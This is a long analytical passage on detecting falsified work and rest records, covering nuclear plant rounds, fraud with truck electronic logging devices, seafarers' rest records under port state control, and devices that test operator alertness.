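Door data can't reveal that a work record is false if the person was actually at the place it names. In 2021 the NRC proposed a $150,000 fine at Turkey Point in Florida, where three mechanics had falsified inspection and maintenance records for a safety-related valve. During a reactor startup at Watts Bar in Tennessee in November 2015, the water level in a vessel that controls the reactor's pressure rose uncontrollably until operators brought in another system. The operators then failed to record the event accurately in the control room log. The natural check on the log would be the plant computer's record of the water level. In 2020 the NRC proposed a fine for the violations connected with this event, but the next year it withdrew both the fine and its finding that the violations were wilful.

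### The yellow placard at River Bend

On September 1, 2019, a shift manager at Entergy's River Bend plant in Louisiana stuck a bright yellow placard on an alarm panel in the control building, where anyone who looked at the panel would see it. An experienced unlicensed operator and a trainee were about to make their round there, and the panel was one of three they had to check.

The NRC (2021) describes a trainee who stopped at a filter unit to ask questions, and whose instructor told him they needed to keep moving. The instructor then walked past three panels, pointed towards them with his left hand, turned his head the other way and called out their numbers as "panel checks". The trainee took this to mean that the instructor had looked at them, and entered all three as satisfactory on a handheld device. The account is so detailed that a camera may have recorded the episode, though the NRC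 doesn't mention one in its summary.

Comparing the records with door data would have shown nothing wrong, since both men walked through the right area at about the right time. The placard came closer to testing attention and cost almost nothing. It also gave a clearer result than a missing door entry, because an operator can enter a room without leaving a trace but can hardly read a panel without seeing a bright yellow sign on it. However, it tested only whether the operators looked, not whether they would have understood an alarm. Operators would also learn to watch for placards if managers used them often. The method also requires a manager who wants to know the result, and Peach Bottom's shift superintendents evidently did not want to know.

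The NRC and Entergy disagreed about what the two men had intended. Entergy argued in *River Bend Pre-Decisional Enforcement Conference* (2021) that each operator had mistakenly thought the other had checked the panels, that neither had broken the rules deliberately, and that its own audit had caught the lapse. The NRC relied on the instructor's testimony that he had known he was required to confirm each reading the trainee entered and to tour every area. The two accounts are compatible on most of the facts, since the instructor could have been honestly mistaken about the panels and still have known that he was not supervising properly.

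The NRC decided that the violation was wilful. In September 2021 it proposed a $150,000 fine for this and two other wilful violations at the plant, a falsified staff examination and the misuse of a key. Its press release, NRC (2021), presents the fine as covering all three, but the agency's list of enforcement actions assigns the whole fine to the misuse of the key and none of it to the incomplete round.

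### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa: the wrong person on a valid card

Cross-checking against door data works only if people use their own cards. In September 2020, an employee at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a seven-reactor plant in Japan owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), took a colleague's card without permission and used it to enter the main control room.

Guards were unsure whether the card was the employee's but let him through. When an electronic identity check rejected him, a guard registered his identifying data to the colleague's card, and the check then accepted him. The door computer would have logged the visit as the colleague's. Comparing its data with the shift roster might have exposed the swap if the colleague was off duty that day and the employee was on the roster but had no recorded entry of his own.

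Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority later learned of a more serious failure at the same plant, where equipment for detecting intruders had been out of order for long periods. In April 2021 it prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the site, which kept the reactors shut down. It lifted the order in December 2023. The order was a far heavier sanction than the American fines for false rounds, but it responded to both failures, so it doesn't show how the regulator would have penalized the use of the borrowed card alone.

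Biometric checks, which compare a fingerprint, face or iris with a stored sample, are the usual way to stop people from using someone else's access card. With these checks, a lost, lent or stolen card should no longer open the door for anyone but its registered holder. They don't show what anyone does inside, and they don't stop a second person from walking in behind the first. Preventing that requires a gate that admits one person at a time.

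The main weakness of identity scanners is that guards can override them. Scanners sometimes reject the right person, and a plant can't leave its operators outside. If a gate wrongly rejects 1% of people and handles 1,000 entries a day, guards must deal with about ten false rejections a day. They will get used to overriding the scanner, and an impostor needs only one guard to do so. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the override changed the stored data, so every later check on that card was wrong too. Requiring a second person to approve any change to stored data would make such an override harder.

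At River Bend, a senior operator checked out, in his own name, a key to a room containing protected computer equipment and gave it to a maintenance supervisor who was not authorised to hold it. Entergy later installed a key cabinet with fingerprint identification and changed its software to verify that a person is authorised before issuing a key. A fingerprint check would have correctly identified the senior operator, but it would not have stopped him from handing over the key afterwards.

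## Electronic logs of truck drivers' hours

Most long-distance trucks in the United States have a device that connects to the engine and automatically records much of the driver's log. Violations of the hours rules fell sharply after the government began requiring these devices in December 2017. Crashes did not fall, and some trucking companies and device vendors learned to falsify the electronic record.

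### The limits and the paper log

A freight truck driver may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, and only within 14 hours of starting work. Loading, fuelling and waiting at a warehouse count toward the 14 hours. After eight hours of driving, the driver must stop driving for at least 30 minutes. Drivers may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 hours in eight days at companies that operate every day. Taking 34 consecutive hours off duty restarts the weekly count.

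Federal limits on truckers' driving hours date from 1937. According to Levinson, in *'Data Driven' Review*, truckers, their employers and their customers have evaded the limits ever since when they got in the way of making money. On a paper log, the driver draws a line across a 24-hour grid to show when he was off duty, in the sleeper berth, driving, or working without driving. The log isn't connected to the truck, so a driver could fill it in at the end of the day to fit the rules, or keep a second logbook for inspectors. Many ships still record their crews' rest on paper.

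Truckers usually earn by the mile, so they often gained as much from a false log as their employers did. An inspector could expose a false log only by finding a fuel receipt or toll record showing that the truck was somewhere else at the time.

### The court defeat over harassment

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, issued a rule in April 2010 that required electronic recorders at companies with poor compliance records. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their trucks, sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in August 2011. Congress had told the agency to ensure that companies did not use such devices to harass drivers, and the court found that the agency had not dealt with this problem. For example, a dispatcher who can see that a truck has been parked for nine hours can press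 a tired driver to get moving.

In 2012 Congress ordered that nearly all long-distance drivers use electronic logs. The resulting rule, FMCSA (2015), defines harassment as a company's use of information from the device in a way that it knew, or should have known, would lead a driver to break the hours rules or drive while ill or tired. Harassment carries a penalty in addition to the one for the underlying violation. The device must also have a mute function, so that messages don't wake a driver in the sleeper berth. OOIDA sued again, but the same court upheld the new rule in 2016.

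An FMCSA survey of drivers at truck stops did not support the claim that electronic logs cause harassment. The project ran from 2012 to 2014, when electronic logs were still largely voluntary, so it is weak evidence about companies that adopted them only because they were required to.

Drivers may keep a paper log instead of an electronic one if they need a log on no more than eight days in any 30, if their vehicle was made before model year 2000, or if they are delivering the vehicle they are driving. Local drivers who use time cards don't need a log.

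### What the device records

The driver logs in to the logging device with an account that the company has set up. When the truck starts moving, the device automatically switches the driver's status to "driving". It records the date, time, satellite position, and the miles and engine hours from the engine whenever the engine starts or stops, whenever the driver's status changes, and every hour while the truck is moving. When the truck has stood still for five minutes, the device prompts the driver to confirm that he is still driving. If he doesn't respond within a minute, it records him as on duty but not driving.

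The driver still enters most of what happens while the truck is parked. He chooses between off duty, sleeper berth and on duty, adds notes and shipment numbers, and certifies each day's record. He can also mark a trip as personal use, which doesn't count as work. If he spends two hours loading and records them as rest, the engine data won't show that the entry is false. The rule therefore requires companies to keep up to eight supporting documents for each day, such as dispatch records, expense receipts and payroll records. FMCSA acknowledged that the devices are very good at checking driving time, but that inspectors still need documents to check other work.

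Drivers and companies may make limited edits, but the device keeps the original entry. The driver must approve any change the company proposes. Neither may turn driving time into rest, although they can correct a mistake about which of two drivers sharing a truck was driving. If the truck moves while nobody is logged in, the device assigns the miles to an "unidentified driver", and the company must find out who was driving or explain the trip.

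At a roadside inspection, the driver sends the log file to the inspector by web service, email, USB or Bluetooth. The inspector's software displays the logs for the current day and the previous seven days and flags apparent violations. If the transfer fails, the inspector can read the logs on the device's screen or a printout.

The electronic log is connected to the engine, so it is good evidence of when the truck moved. It is much weaker evidence of who drove, because the device records whoever is logged in as the driver.

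### Fewer violations, but no fewer crashes

In 2015, FMCSA forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It estimated annual benefits of about $3.0 billion and costs of about $1.8 billion. Reduced paperwork accounted for $2.4 billion of the benefits and fewer crashes for only about $570 million, so the safety benefits alone did not justify the cost.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested the mandate's effects in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*. They analysed about four million roadside inspections, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. They compared the period before the mandate with the first months of light enforcement and with the strict enforcement that began on April 1, 2018, when inspectors started ordering drivers without a device off the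 road. They also compared companies by size. Most of the largest fleets already had electronic logs, so the mandate changed little for them and they could serve as a comparison group for the small companies.

The worst violations of the hours rules fell by about 36% after the electronic log mandate and by more than 50% under strict enforcement. Crashes did not fall, and speeding rose among small companies.

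Scott and colleagues propose an explanation from criminology called "offence displacement", in which monitoring one kind of misconduct pushes people towards another. Suppose a warehouse keeps a driver waiting for four hours. With a paper log, he could record the wait as rest and drive late into the night. An electronic log leaves him 10 hours of his 14-hour window, less his break. He earns more if he covers more miles in that time, and the device doesn't stop him from speeding.

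The result on violations is good evidence that the mandate changed behaviour, but the percentages probably overstate the change somewhat. Inspectors find most hours violations by reading the log, so they count a driver as compliant if the company has falsified it skilfully.

The crash result is harder to interpret. The regulator had forecast that the mandate would prevent fewer than one in 200 of the more than 400,000 crashes involving large trucks that US police record in a typical year. A study of all crashes could easily miss a change that small, especially as 2018 was a boom year for freight, so the absence of a fall doesn't by itself refute the forecast. The increase in speeding is stronger evidence against it, because the forecast assumed that drivers would rest more and otherwise drive as before. According to the university's summary, the mandate may have contributed to an overall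 increase in crashes, but the evidence for that seems weaker than the evidence on violations.

The regulator, FMCSA, still says on its website that the technology is helping to improve highway safety, but FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the government cannot confirm that it has. When FMCSA asked in 2022 how it should revise the rule, it received more than a thousand comments, many of them from truckers who said the mandate wasn't making roads safer, according to *A ‘historic’ crackdown* in Land Line, OOIDA's own magazine. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main trade group for trucking companies, wants to keep the devices and make them harder to falsify.

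### Drivers who did not exist

At about 1:36 a.m. on a December night in 2022, a tractor-trailer hit the back of a party bus on Interstate 64 near Williamsburg, Virginia. The truck was on cruise control at 65.5 mph, and the bus was going about 20 to 25 mph. Engine data showed that the truck driver never braked, Trucking Dive reported. Three people on the bus died. Nine others and the truck driver were seriously injured, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

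The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's fatigue from driving too long with too little opportunity to sleep. His employer, Triton Logistics, had created fictitious driver accounts in its electronic logging system, which let its drivers exceed the limits on driving time. The bus company had also broken rules by running a poorly maintained and improperly registered bus with a driver who did not have the right licence.

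A company can falsify a driver's hours even if the logging device records every mile correctly, by assigning some of the miles to someone who never drove them. The rule provides for an original record that the driver cannot erase, but that record doesn't help when the company lies about who the driver is. The NRC can check reactor operators' names against the licences it has issued, but in trucking the states issue the licences and the company creates the drivers' accounts. An inspector who stops the truck can ask where the second driver is, but most trucks are not inspected on most days.

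The NTSB recommended that FMCSA strengthen its requirements to prevent companies from creating fake accounts. According to CDLLife's *NTSB recommends stricter ELD regulations*, the NTSB wanted vendors to keep an audit log showing who edited a record and any change to the list of active drivers, with dates, times and drivers' licence numbers. Such a log would have helped against Triton, provided the vendor was honest.

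### When the vendor changes the record

In November 2026 the Department of Transportation described frauds in which the vendor's staff took part. Companies could call a support line and have someone erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was moving. Some uploaded fake logs during a roadside inspection to hide an overworked driver from the inspector, who relies on the uploaded file. In a video the department released, a driver phones to ask for a new shift, and within seconds his device shows 14 fresh hours.

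Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph because someone had shortened the driving time but not the distance. If a truck really travelled at 65 mph, a log that shows 130 mph omits half its driving time. Smaller deletions are harder to detect. A truck that takes 14 hours to cover 840 miles averages 60 mph. Deleting three of those hours raises the logged average to 76 mph, which is suspicious but not impossible on an open highway in the West. A program that compares distance with time would catch the first truck but might miss the second. It would not catch a fictitious driver whose miles and hours were consistent.

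The ATA nevertheless wants FMCSA to run such checks automatically on every file. FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* lists impossible distances, out-of-sequence file numbers and altered driver details among the signs that software could flag for a human reviewer. The ATA also wants vendors to have a verified presence in the United States so investigators can reach them. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would ban foreign-based entities from editing the records, according to Overdrive (2026).

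### Devices that vendors certify themselves

Dishonest vendors got onto FMCSA's list easily because the regulator did not test their devices. According to FMCSA, a vendor fills in an online form, certifies that it has sufficiently tested each model and that the model meets the specifications, and receives an identification number. FMCSA then adds the device to a public list, which trucking companies can easily mistake for a list of approved products. Other industries that let companies certify their own compliance run a similar risk.

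On December 1, 2025, FMCSA announced what it called a complete overhaul of how it reviews applications to register logging devices. According to NEFI's *Recent News*, reviewers now check the vendor's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with the lists of active, inactive and revoked devices. They then approve it, ask for more information, send it for further review or reject it. The comparison addresses a weakness in the old process, which FMCSA said had made it easy to register a revoked device again.

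Lockridge (2025) points out in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* that the overhaul did not include third-party certification, in which an independent laboratory tests the device. Reviewing documents can expose a vendor that has copied someone else's photographs, but it can't reveal whether the vendor's support staff will erase three hours from a driver's log on request. An independent laboratory might miss that too, since a vendor can add the service after the test. The ATA's proposal therefore includes both independent testing before certification and regular reviews of devices afterward.

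### How many devices FMCSA has revoked

FMCSA's main sanction against a bad device is to revoke it. Companies then have up to 60 days to replace it, after which inspectors order drivers who still use it to stop driving. Until they get a replacement, drivers use paper logs or logging software, so a crackdown on false electronic logs temporarily returns many of them to the records that were easiest to falsify.

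In the autumn of 2025 the regulator was removing only a few devices at a time: three on September 4, one on September 19 and five on October 17 (FMCSA, 2025). Press counts for that year differ. Truckers News' *FMCSA creates new review process for electronic logging devices* (2025) gives 23 by early December and Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* gives 25, while FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026) gives 38 for the whole year. The first two omit a batch that FMCSA removed on December 30, so they are compatible with the third.

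FMCSA's *News and Events* (2026) lists 121 electronic logging devices removed on November 12, 2026. Some reports, including Guthrie's *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*, say the agency removed 133. Land Line explains that vendors withdrew the other 12 themselves. FMCSA reinstated one device on November 18, leaving 120 of the 121 revoked.

Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026) counted 60 revocations by FMCSA that year before November. The batches with known dates add up to 58: four devices on January 13, nine on February 12, 14 on March 4, three in early May, 12 on May 20, one on June 23, ten on July 9 and five on August 6. Adding the November revocations brings the total for 2026 to about 180 by mid-November.

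This figure counts revocations, and the number of separate products is smaller because the November list often has separate lines for the Android and iPhone versions of a device. Eight of its lines, from seven vendors, share a device identifier, which suggests that several vendors were selling versions of the same product. Heavy Duty Trucking reported in June 2026 that researchers at a freight association think dozens of registered devices may run on the same software platform. If they are right, revoking one brand may leave the same weakness on the market under another name.

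A device called PremierRide Logs appears in both the January and July batches, with the same model number and identifier. FMCSA must have put it back on the list and then found it deficient again within six months.

The total of 121 revoked devices doesn't measure fraud either, because FMCSA usually gives no reason for a revocation beyond saying that the company failed to meet the minimum requirements. Its administrator, Derek Barrs, said that every device on the list should be "compliant, secure, and actively supported", so some of the 121 may have been old products that their vendors no longer maintained. The lack of detail also makes it harder for an honest vendor to fix a fault. In May 2026 the vendor of Safe ELD said that it had made the changes FMCSA asked for and was still trying to understand what was wrong, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA's ELD registry cleanup* (2026).

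FMCSA planned to propose a revision of the whole rule in November 2026. Its 2022 request for comments covered device certification, revoking devices, malfunctions, technical specifications and trucks with engines made before 2000. The Department of Transportation has since said that the exemption for those older engines will stay. OOIDA wants a rigorous federal certification process, and ATA wants independent organisations to do the technical work while FMCSA keeps control of standards and enforcement.

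Under a smaller change that took effect in July 2026, drivers no longer have to carry a printed manual for the device. FreightWaves' *FMCSA drops rule requiring trucks maintain printed ELD manual* (2026) reports that 18 of 24 comments supported the change. The few opponents said that drivers and police often don't know how to find the electronic version, which could matter when a roadside inspector comes across an unfamiliar device.

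### Canada's certificates and Europe's driver cards

Canada requires third-party certification of electronic logging devices, which the United States has so far avoided. A body accredited by the government tests each device before a company may use it, and Transport Canada's *List of electronic logging devices* shows 106 certified devices. Testing should keep out devices that don't work and vendors that exist only on paper. It gives less protection against a company that invents a driver, since the device may still work as designed.

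The European Union's system deals with that problem more directly. Trucks there carry a tachograph, a sealed device that records speed, distance and driving time. Each driver must have a personal smart card, issued by a national authority that checks that the driver doesn't already hold one from another member state. The driver inserts the card before setting off, and both the card and the tachograph store the driver's activity, so an inspector can compare the two records. To invent a driver, a European company would have to get a second card from the government, whereas Triton only had to create an account.

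A tachograph needs official approval, including a security evaluation, before it goes on sale. Approved workshops install and seal it, then check it at least every two years. Since June 2019, new trucks have had a "smart" version that also records the vehicle's position by satellite at the start and end of the working day and at intervals in between. Inspectors can read some of its data by short-range radio as the truck drives past, including signs of tampering or of driving without a valid card, and use it to decide which trucks to stop.

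Police in Europe still catch drivers with devices that interfere with the tachograph's motion sensor, and drivers using a colleague's card. A borrowed driver card creates the same problem as the borrowed pass at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, but it carries its holder's photograph, which an officer who stops the truck can compare with the driver's face. The radio check can't detect a borrowed card because the card is valid.

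## Seafarers' rest records and inspection in foreign ports

Someone on board writes down the hours in a seafarer's rest record, on paper or in a program, and a senior officer signs them. The hours are not measured automatically, as they are in a truck's electronic log, which takes driving time from the engine. The country responsible for the ship may be thousands of miles away, so the people most likely to look at the record are inspectors in foreign ports. They usually read it but rarely check whether it is accurate.

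### Flag states and port states

A merchant ship flies the flag of the country that registers it, called the flag state. The flag state certifies the ship, approves its minimum crew and must ensure that the owner follows the international conventions the state has joined. Owners can choose where to register, and some choose a country their ships rarely visit. Many flag states also leave ship surveys to private companies.

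The countries a ship visits can inspect it as well, under a system called port state control. Their officers board foreign ships, check them against the same conventions, and can detain a ship until its owner fixes serious defects. They can also ban repeat offenders.

A single port has little power over a ship that will soon leave, so neighbouring countries pool their inspections. Canada and 26 European countries do this under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which suspended Russia in May 2022. Eight similar agreements cover other regions, and the US Coast Guard runs its own programme. Paris MoU members enter their results in a shared database and use it to select the riskiest ships for inspection. They also rank flag states by how often their ships are detained. Between 2023 and 2025, members detained ships under Norway's flag in 23 of 1,742 inspections and ships under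 Cameroon's in 44 of 138, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

In 2025 members carried out 16,474 inspections and found deficiencies in 9,879 of them, or 60%. They detained ships 688 times and imposed 19 bans. The detention rate was 4.18%, up from about 3% in 2019, though it had been close to 3.9% in 2016 and 2017. The organisation looked for a main cause of the increase and found none. Members of the Tokyo MoU, the corresponding agreement for Asia and the Pacific, carried out a record 35,546 inspections and found deficiencies in 23,230, according to *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025*. The detention rate there has been falling but is still higher than before the pandemic.

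Fire safety accounts for about 17% of the deficiencies in the Paris region, and fire doors alone for about 3%. An inspector can see that a fire door doesn't close, but not how long the second officer slept on a given day.

### The rest rules and the record

The International Labour Organization's Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 (MLC) and the International Maritime Organization's STCW convention, on training, certification and watchkeeping, both set minimum rest for seafarers. Under both, a seafarer must normally have at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days. The 10 hours may be split into no more than two periods, one of them at least six hours long, and no more than 14 hours may pass between rest periods. The MLC also lets a flag state limit work instead, to 14 hours in any 24 and 72 hours in any seven days. Over a week, the work limit is much stricter,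 because the rest rule allows up to 91 hours of work.

The ship must keep a record of each seafarer's daily hours, signed by the seafarer and by the master (the captain) or someone the master appoints. The seafarer gets a copy. The master is also responsible for the work schedule, so may have to sign a record showing that the schedule was illegal.

The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Shipping and Rest*, a guide for shipping companies and crews, cites research that staying awake for 17 to 19 hours can affect behaviour as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. The agency has also warned in a safety message that breaking the rest rules may lead to detention and fines.

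### What seafarers and inspectors told researchers

Researchers at the World Maritime University in Sweden, which the IMO founded, have made two large studies of how crews keep these records. The first, *A Culture of Adjustment* (Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, 2020), drew on 71 interviews with 81 people, including seafarers, port inspectors, accident investigators and shipowners' representatives. It also drew on two focus groups, one with port inspectors and one with inspectors from the International Transport Workers' Federation, a group of unions.

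The researchers found that false recording was widespread, and that seafarers, companies, flag states and port states all recognised the problem but failed to address it. Seventeen of the 20 seafarers blamed crews too small for the work. Lloyd's List reported in *‘Systemic failures’ of safe manning rules* that one seafarer told the researchers "everything is geared towards upholding this lie".

An article in Marine Policy also draws on interviews with 20 seafarers, nearly all of whom had adjusted their records. The university's study included the same number of seafarers, so the article may well use the same interviews and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Interviews with 20 people can show how and why crews falsify records, but not how common this is.

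In the second study, *Quantifying an Inconvenient Truth*, Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that with an online survey, which ran in six languages from June to December 2022. Of the 9,214 people who opened it, 6,304 from 113 countries gave usable answers.

| Seafarers' answers in the 2022 survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Exceed the limits at least once a month | 88.3% |
| Exceed them more than ten times a month | 16.5% |
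| Rest less than 10 hours a day on average | 28.1% |
| Never adjust their records | 31.6% |
| Average working week | 74.9 hours |
| Had no full day off during the whole contract | 78.3% |

About two-thirds of these seafarers adjust records at least sometimes, if nearly everyone who didn't answer "never" does so. The survey asked about "adjustment" because the researchers wanted to avoid words like "cheating". The neutral wording probably made people more willing to answer, but some may have counted correcting an honest mistake as adjustment.

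Bhatia and colleagues point out that the sample is 16 times the recommended size for a population of seafarers. This reduces random error, but the respondents chose to take part, so the results may still be biased. Exhausted seafarers may have been keener to answer, and about three-quarters of the respondents were officers. A charity founded by the transport workers' federation paid for both studies, although the researchers say it did not influence the second. On the other hand, shipowners' associations helped to promote the survey, and some seafarers must have hesitated to admit an offence even anonymously. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but the bias would have to be enormous for the true problem to be small when the survey found 88%.

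Seafarers in the survey reported an average of 11.5 hours of work and 10.8 hours of rest a day, which leaves 1.7 hours unexplained. Some of the gap may be rounding, and some may be time that seafarers didn't know how to classify. Either way, their accounts of their hours on a particular day will not be precise.

### Why an honest record is risky

A chief officer who works 15 hours on a day in port can avoid scrutiny by recording only 13. If he records 15, the recording program may flag a violation, and he or the master will have to explain it to the company. The entry also stays in the record, where an inspector at the next port can find it.

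In the survey, 80.2% of respondents chose avoiding problems during inspections as a reason for adjusting records, 75.0% chose avoiding problems with the company, and 31.1% chose financial benefits. Many seafarers work on short contracts and fear not getting another. Participants in the 2020 study described programs "gamed for success", which encourage the crew to change an entry until the warning disappears. Such a program could help a master plan rest in advance, but crews who use it after the work is done mostly learn which entries trigger warnings.

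The officer worked 15 hours because the ship had too few people to share the work. Each flag state approves a minimum crew for each ship, and the IMO's principles for setting it are not binding. Baumler and colleagues concluded that in most cases nobody follows those principles, and that crews are too small for busy periods in port. They particularly criticize ships with only two watchkeepers, who alternate six hours on and six hours off. Each is scheduled for 12 hours of rest a day, only two more than the minimum. If a handover or an arrival in port cuts into both six-hour breaks, the watchkeeper no longer gets the unbroken six hours that the rules require.

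According to Baumler and colleagues, port officers systematically check only the watch schedule and the rest record, and they rarely assess whether the record is accurate. A false record that matches the schedule passes inspection, while an honest record of overwork can get the ship into trouble. Flag states then receive records that show crews getting enough rest, so they have no reason to require larger crews.

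The claim that small crews are the root cause is the weakest step in the argument. It relies mainly on testimony from seafarers, who would benefit from having more colleagues. Poor planning by companies could cause the same overwork, and bonuses could lead to some false entries even on a well-staffed ship. But six-hour watches leave almost no time for extra work, and that can be calculated without anyone's testimony. Comparing similar ships with two and three watchkeepers would test the claim better than more interviews.

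If the claim is right, better detection alone won't give crews more sleep. They are in a similar position to the nuclear plant operators who weren't given enough time for their rounds. Half of the seafarers surveyed said they report violations to their company, and only 22.4% said companies respond by adding crew.

### Checking one day's rest

To test a rest record, an inspector needs evidence that the person who wrote it didn't control. Port calls are the best place to start, because ships need many of their crew to moor and to handle cargo. Ships also broadcast their position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), and receivers on shore store the broadcasts. If a chief officer on a small container ship recorded two six-hour periods of rest in one day, for example, an inspector could use the AIS data to check whether either period overlapped with a port call.

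| Entry in the rest record | Other evidence | What the inspector should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Rest, 00:00–06:00 | Position data: the ship berthed between 01:10 and 01:50 | Who was in charge at the bow? |
| Work, 06:00–12:00 | Ship's logbook: he supervised cargo | None, but the same crew wrote both |
| Rest, 12:00–18:00 | Terminal's loading papers: his signature at 14:30 | How long was he up? |

If he worked during the berthing and got up to sign the papers, he could still have had more than 11 hours of rest in total. He would have broken the rules anyway, because his longest unbroken rest would have been four hours and ten minutes. An inspector who only adds up the hours would miss the violation.

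The position data prove that the ship moved, not that the chief officer was awake. Door-card data at nuclear plants have the same limitation. An inspector therefore has to follow up with questions, and also has to convert the times, because position reports use universal time and the ship's clock may not. The logbook is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants in the 2020 study thought crews could adjust any record on board, including official logbooks, maintenance records and drill records. Papers from the terminal, the pilot or the port are better evidence because the crew can't rewrite them later.

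A quicker test is to look for records that are too regular. If the chief officer's entries are identical every day for a month in which the ship called at eight ports at different hours, at least some of the entries are probably false.

Inspectors rarely do any of this. They told Baumler and colleagues that they have too many items to check and too little time and staff. Inspectors also need "clear grounds" to go beyond the initial inspection to a detailed one. A false record that is consistent gives them no such grounds, and they would need the detailed inspection to discover that it was false.

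Baumler and colleagues recommended checking the accuracy of rest records in every initial inspection, and treating a two-watch system alone as clear grounds for a more detailed inspection. They also proposed a campaign in which all ports concentrate on rest hours for a few months. The Paris MoU ran a similar campaign on wages and employment contracts in autumn 2024. Officers detained 30 of 3,863 ships over wages or contracts, and the organisation judged compliance good. Contracts are easier to check than hours of rest, so a campaign on rest would first need training in cross-checking, as the researchers pointed out.

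### The NCL Salten

Shortly before 6 a.m. on May 22, 2025, the container ship NCL Salten ran aground in the Trondheimsfjord in Norway and narrowly missed a house, Newsday (2025) reported. None of the 16 people on board was hurt. The ship had failed to turn and continued straight ahead at about 16 knots, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025).

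The second officer told police that he had fallen asleep alone on watch, and prosecutors charged him with negligent navigation. The Norwegian police (Politiet, 2025) said the next day that they were also examining whether the ship had enough people on the bridge and had followed the rest rules. They said the captain was a suspect as a matter of routine for this reason.

Norwegian port state control officers inspected the ship after tugs refloated it on May 27. They confirmed that the bridge alarm, which should sound if the officer on watch stops responding, had been switched off before the grounding. They also found that the ship's safety management system did not meet requirements and set a three-month deadline for correcting it. An escape hatch from the engine room was too heavy to open easily. The reported findings include nothing about rest records.

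There was reason to look at the rest records. The ship had called at three ports in the previous 24 hours, according to Helen Sampson, a professor who directs a research centre on seafarers, in Cardiff University's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care*. Three calls mean about six arrivals and departures, or one every four hours on average. The second officer may not have worked on all of them, but at least some of the crew must have had difficulty getting six unbroken hours of rest.

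The ship's paperwork gave little warning of the grounding. It sailed under the flag of Cyprus, which is on the Paris MoU's White List, the highest of three categories. A forum thread, *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway* (2025), reports that the Norwegian company that had chartered the ship said its most recent inspection, in Rotterdam that January, covered its condition and safety culture. Either the safety system had deteriorated in the four months since, or the inspection had missed its faults. The grounding was the ship's third in three years, according to The Loadstar's *'No lookouts on either ship' says MAIB report on box ship-tanker collision*.

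The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority did not list the case among its open investigations in April 2026, so the public account depends on the port inspection and the police. That account doesn't establish how much the second officer had slept.

Accident investigators elsewhere have examined fatigue in more depth than port officers, because they have more time and better access. *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit, describes a chief officer who fell asleep on the bridge with the alarm off while his ship headed for the Danish coast. The master arrived in time to correct the course. The investigators made recommendations on fatigue and crew size to the company and the flag state.

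In another case, The Maritime Executive's *Singapore Cites Fatigue, Manning and Safety Culture in Fatal 2024 Accident* reports that a second mate told investigators after the accident that he had rested for two hours in 38.5. He had just travelled from Sri Lanka to join the ship, and an unannounced fire alarm test interrupted the rest he got. The ship was also inspected during that port call, and inspections add to the crew's work when they are already busiest.

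### What ports can enforce without a central inspectorate

Port state control reaches most ships that trade in a region, although no international agency sends its own inspectors aboard, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. In 2025, the Tokyo MoU's members inspected 19,980 of the roughly 30,000 ships operating in their region, or about two-thirds. A port needs no permission from the flag state to inspect a ship, and a detention immediately costs the owner money. Ports also have their own reason to look for bad hulls and faulty engines, because a wreck or oil spill would be on their coast.

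Port inspectors have little reason to spend hours on a foreign sailor's timesheet. Their effort also varies widely, even among countries in the same inspection agreement. In West and Central Africa, Ghana found deficiencies in 44.8% of its 288 inspections in 2025 and Cameroon in 0.4% of its 249, according to the Abuja MoU's *Report of Annual Port State Inspection Data (APSID 2025)*. Different ships call at the two countries, but that can hardly explain a hundredfold difference. An owner with tired crews or bad equipment has an incentive to use lenient ports. Some ships avoid inspection altogether by passing through coastal waters without calling at a port. The Paris MoU also reports a rise in ships with false flags and fraudulent certificates.

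The members of a port inspection agreement could improve checks on rest records without creating a new agency. They could agree to treat a mismatch between a ship's rest records and its port calls as clear grounds for a more detailed inspection, and they could use position data to decide which arriving ships to inspect. Crew size is harder for them to change. Port officers can stop a ship that sails with fewer people than its minimum crew, but they normally have to accept the minimum that the flag state approved.

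## Devices that test whether the person is awake

The second officer of the NCL Salten, who told police he had fallen asleep alone on watch, was present on the bridge but not attentive. A door reader or a camera can record presence, but attention is harder to measure. An attentive operator would notice a change that calls for action early enough to respond, and nobody can directly observe what a person would notice. Engineers therefore build devices that measure signs of attention, such as pressure on a pedal or the direction of a driver's eyes.

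### What each device measures

The oldest design is the "deadman" pedal or handle on a train. The driver holds it in a set position, and if he lets go, the system cuts the power and applies the brakes. It works continuously but requires only steady pressure from the driver.

A train alerter gives a signal at intervals and stops the train if the driver doesn't press a button or move a control in time. A ship's bridge alarm works similarly, but it alerts other people instead of stopping the ship.

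Some cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves but still need a driver to supervise. Many measure steering torque, the slight turning force that a hand puts on the wheel. Others use a camera to estimate where the driver is looking. If the system detects no hand on the wheel, or detects that the driver is looking away from the road, the car warns the driver and may eventually switch the automation off.

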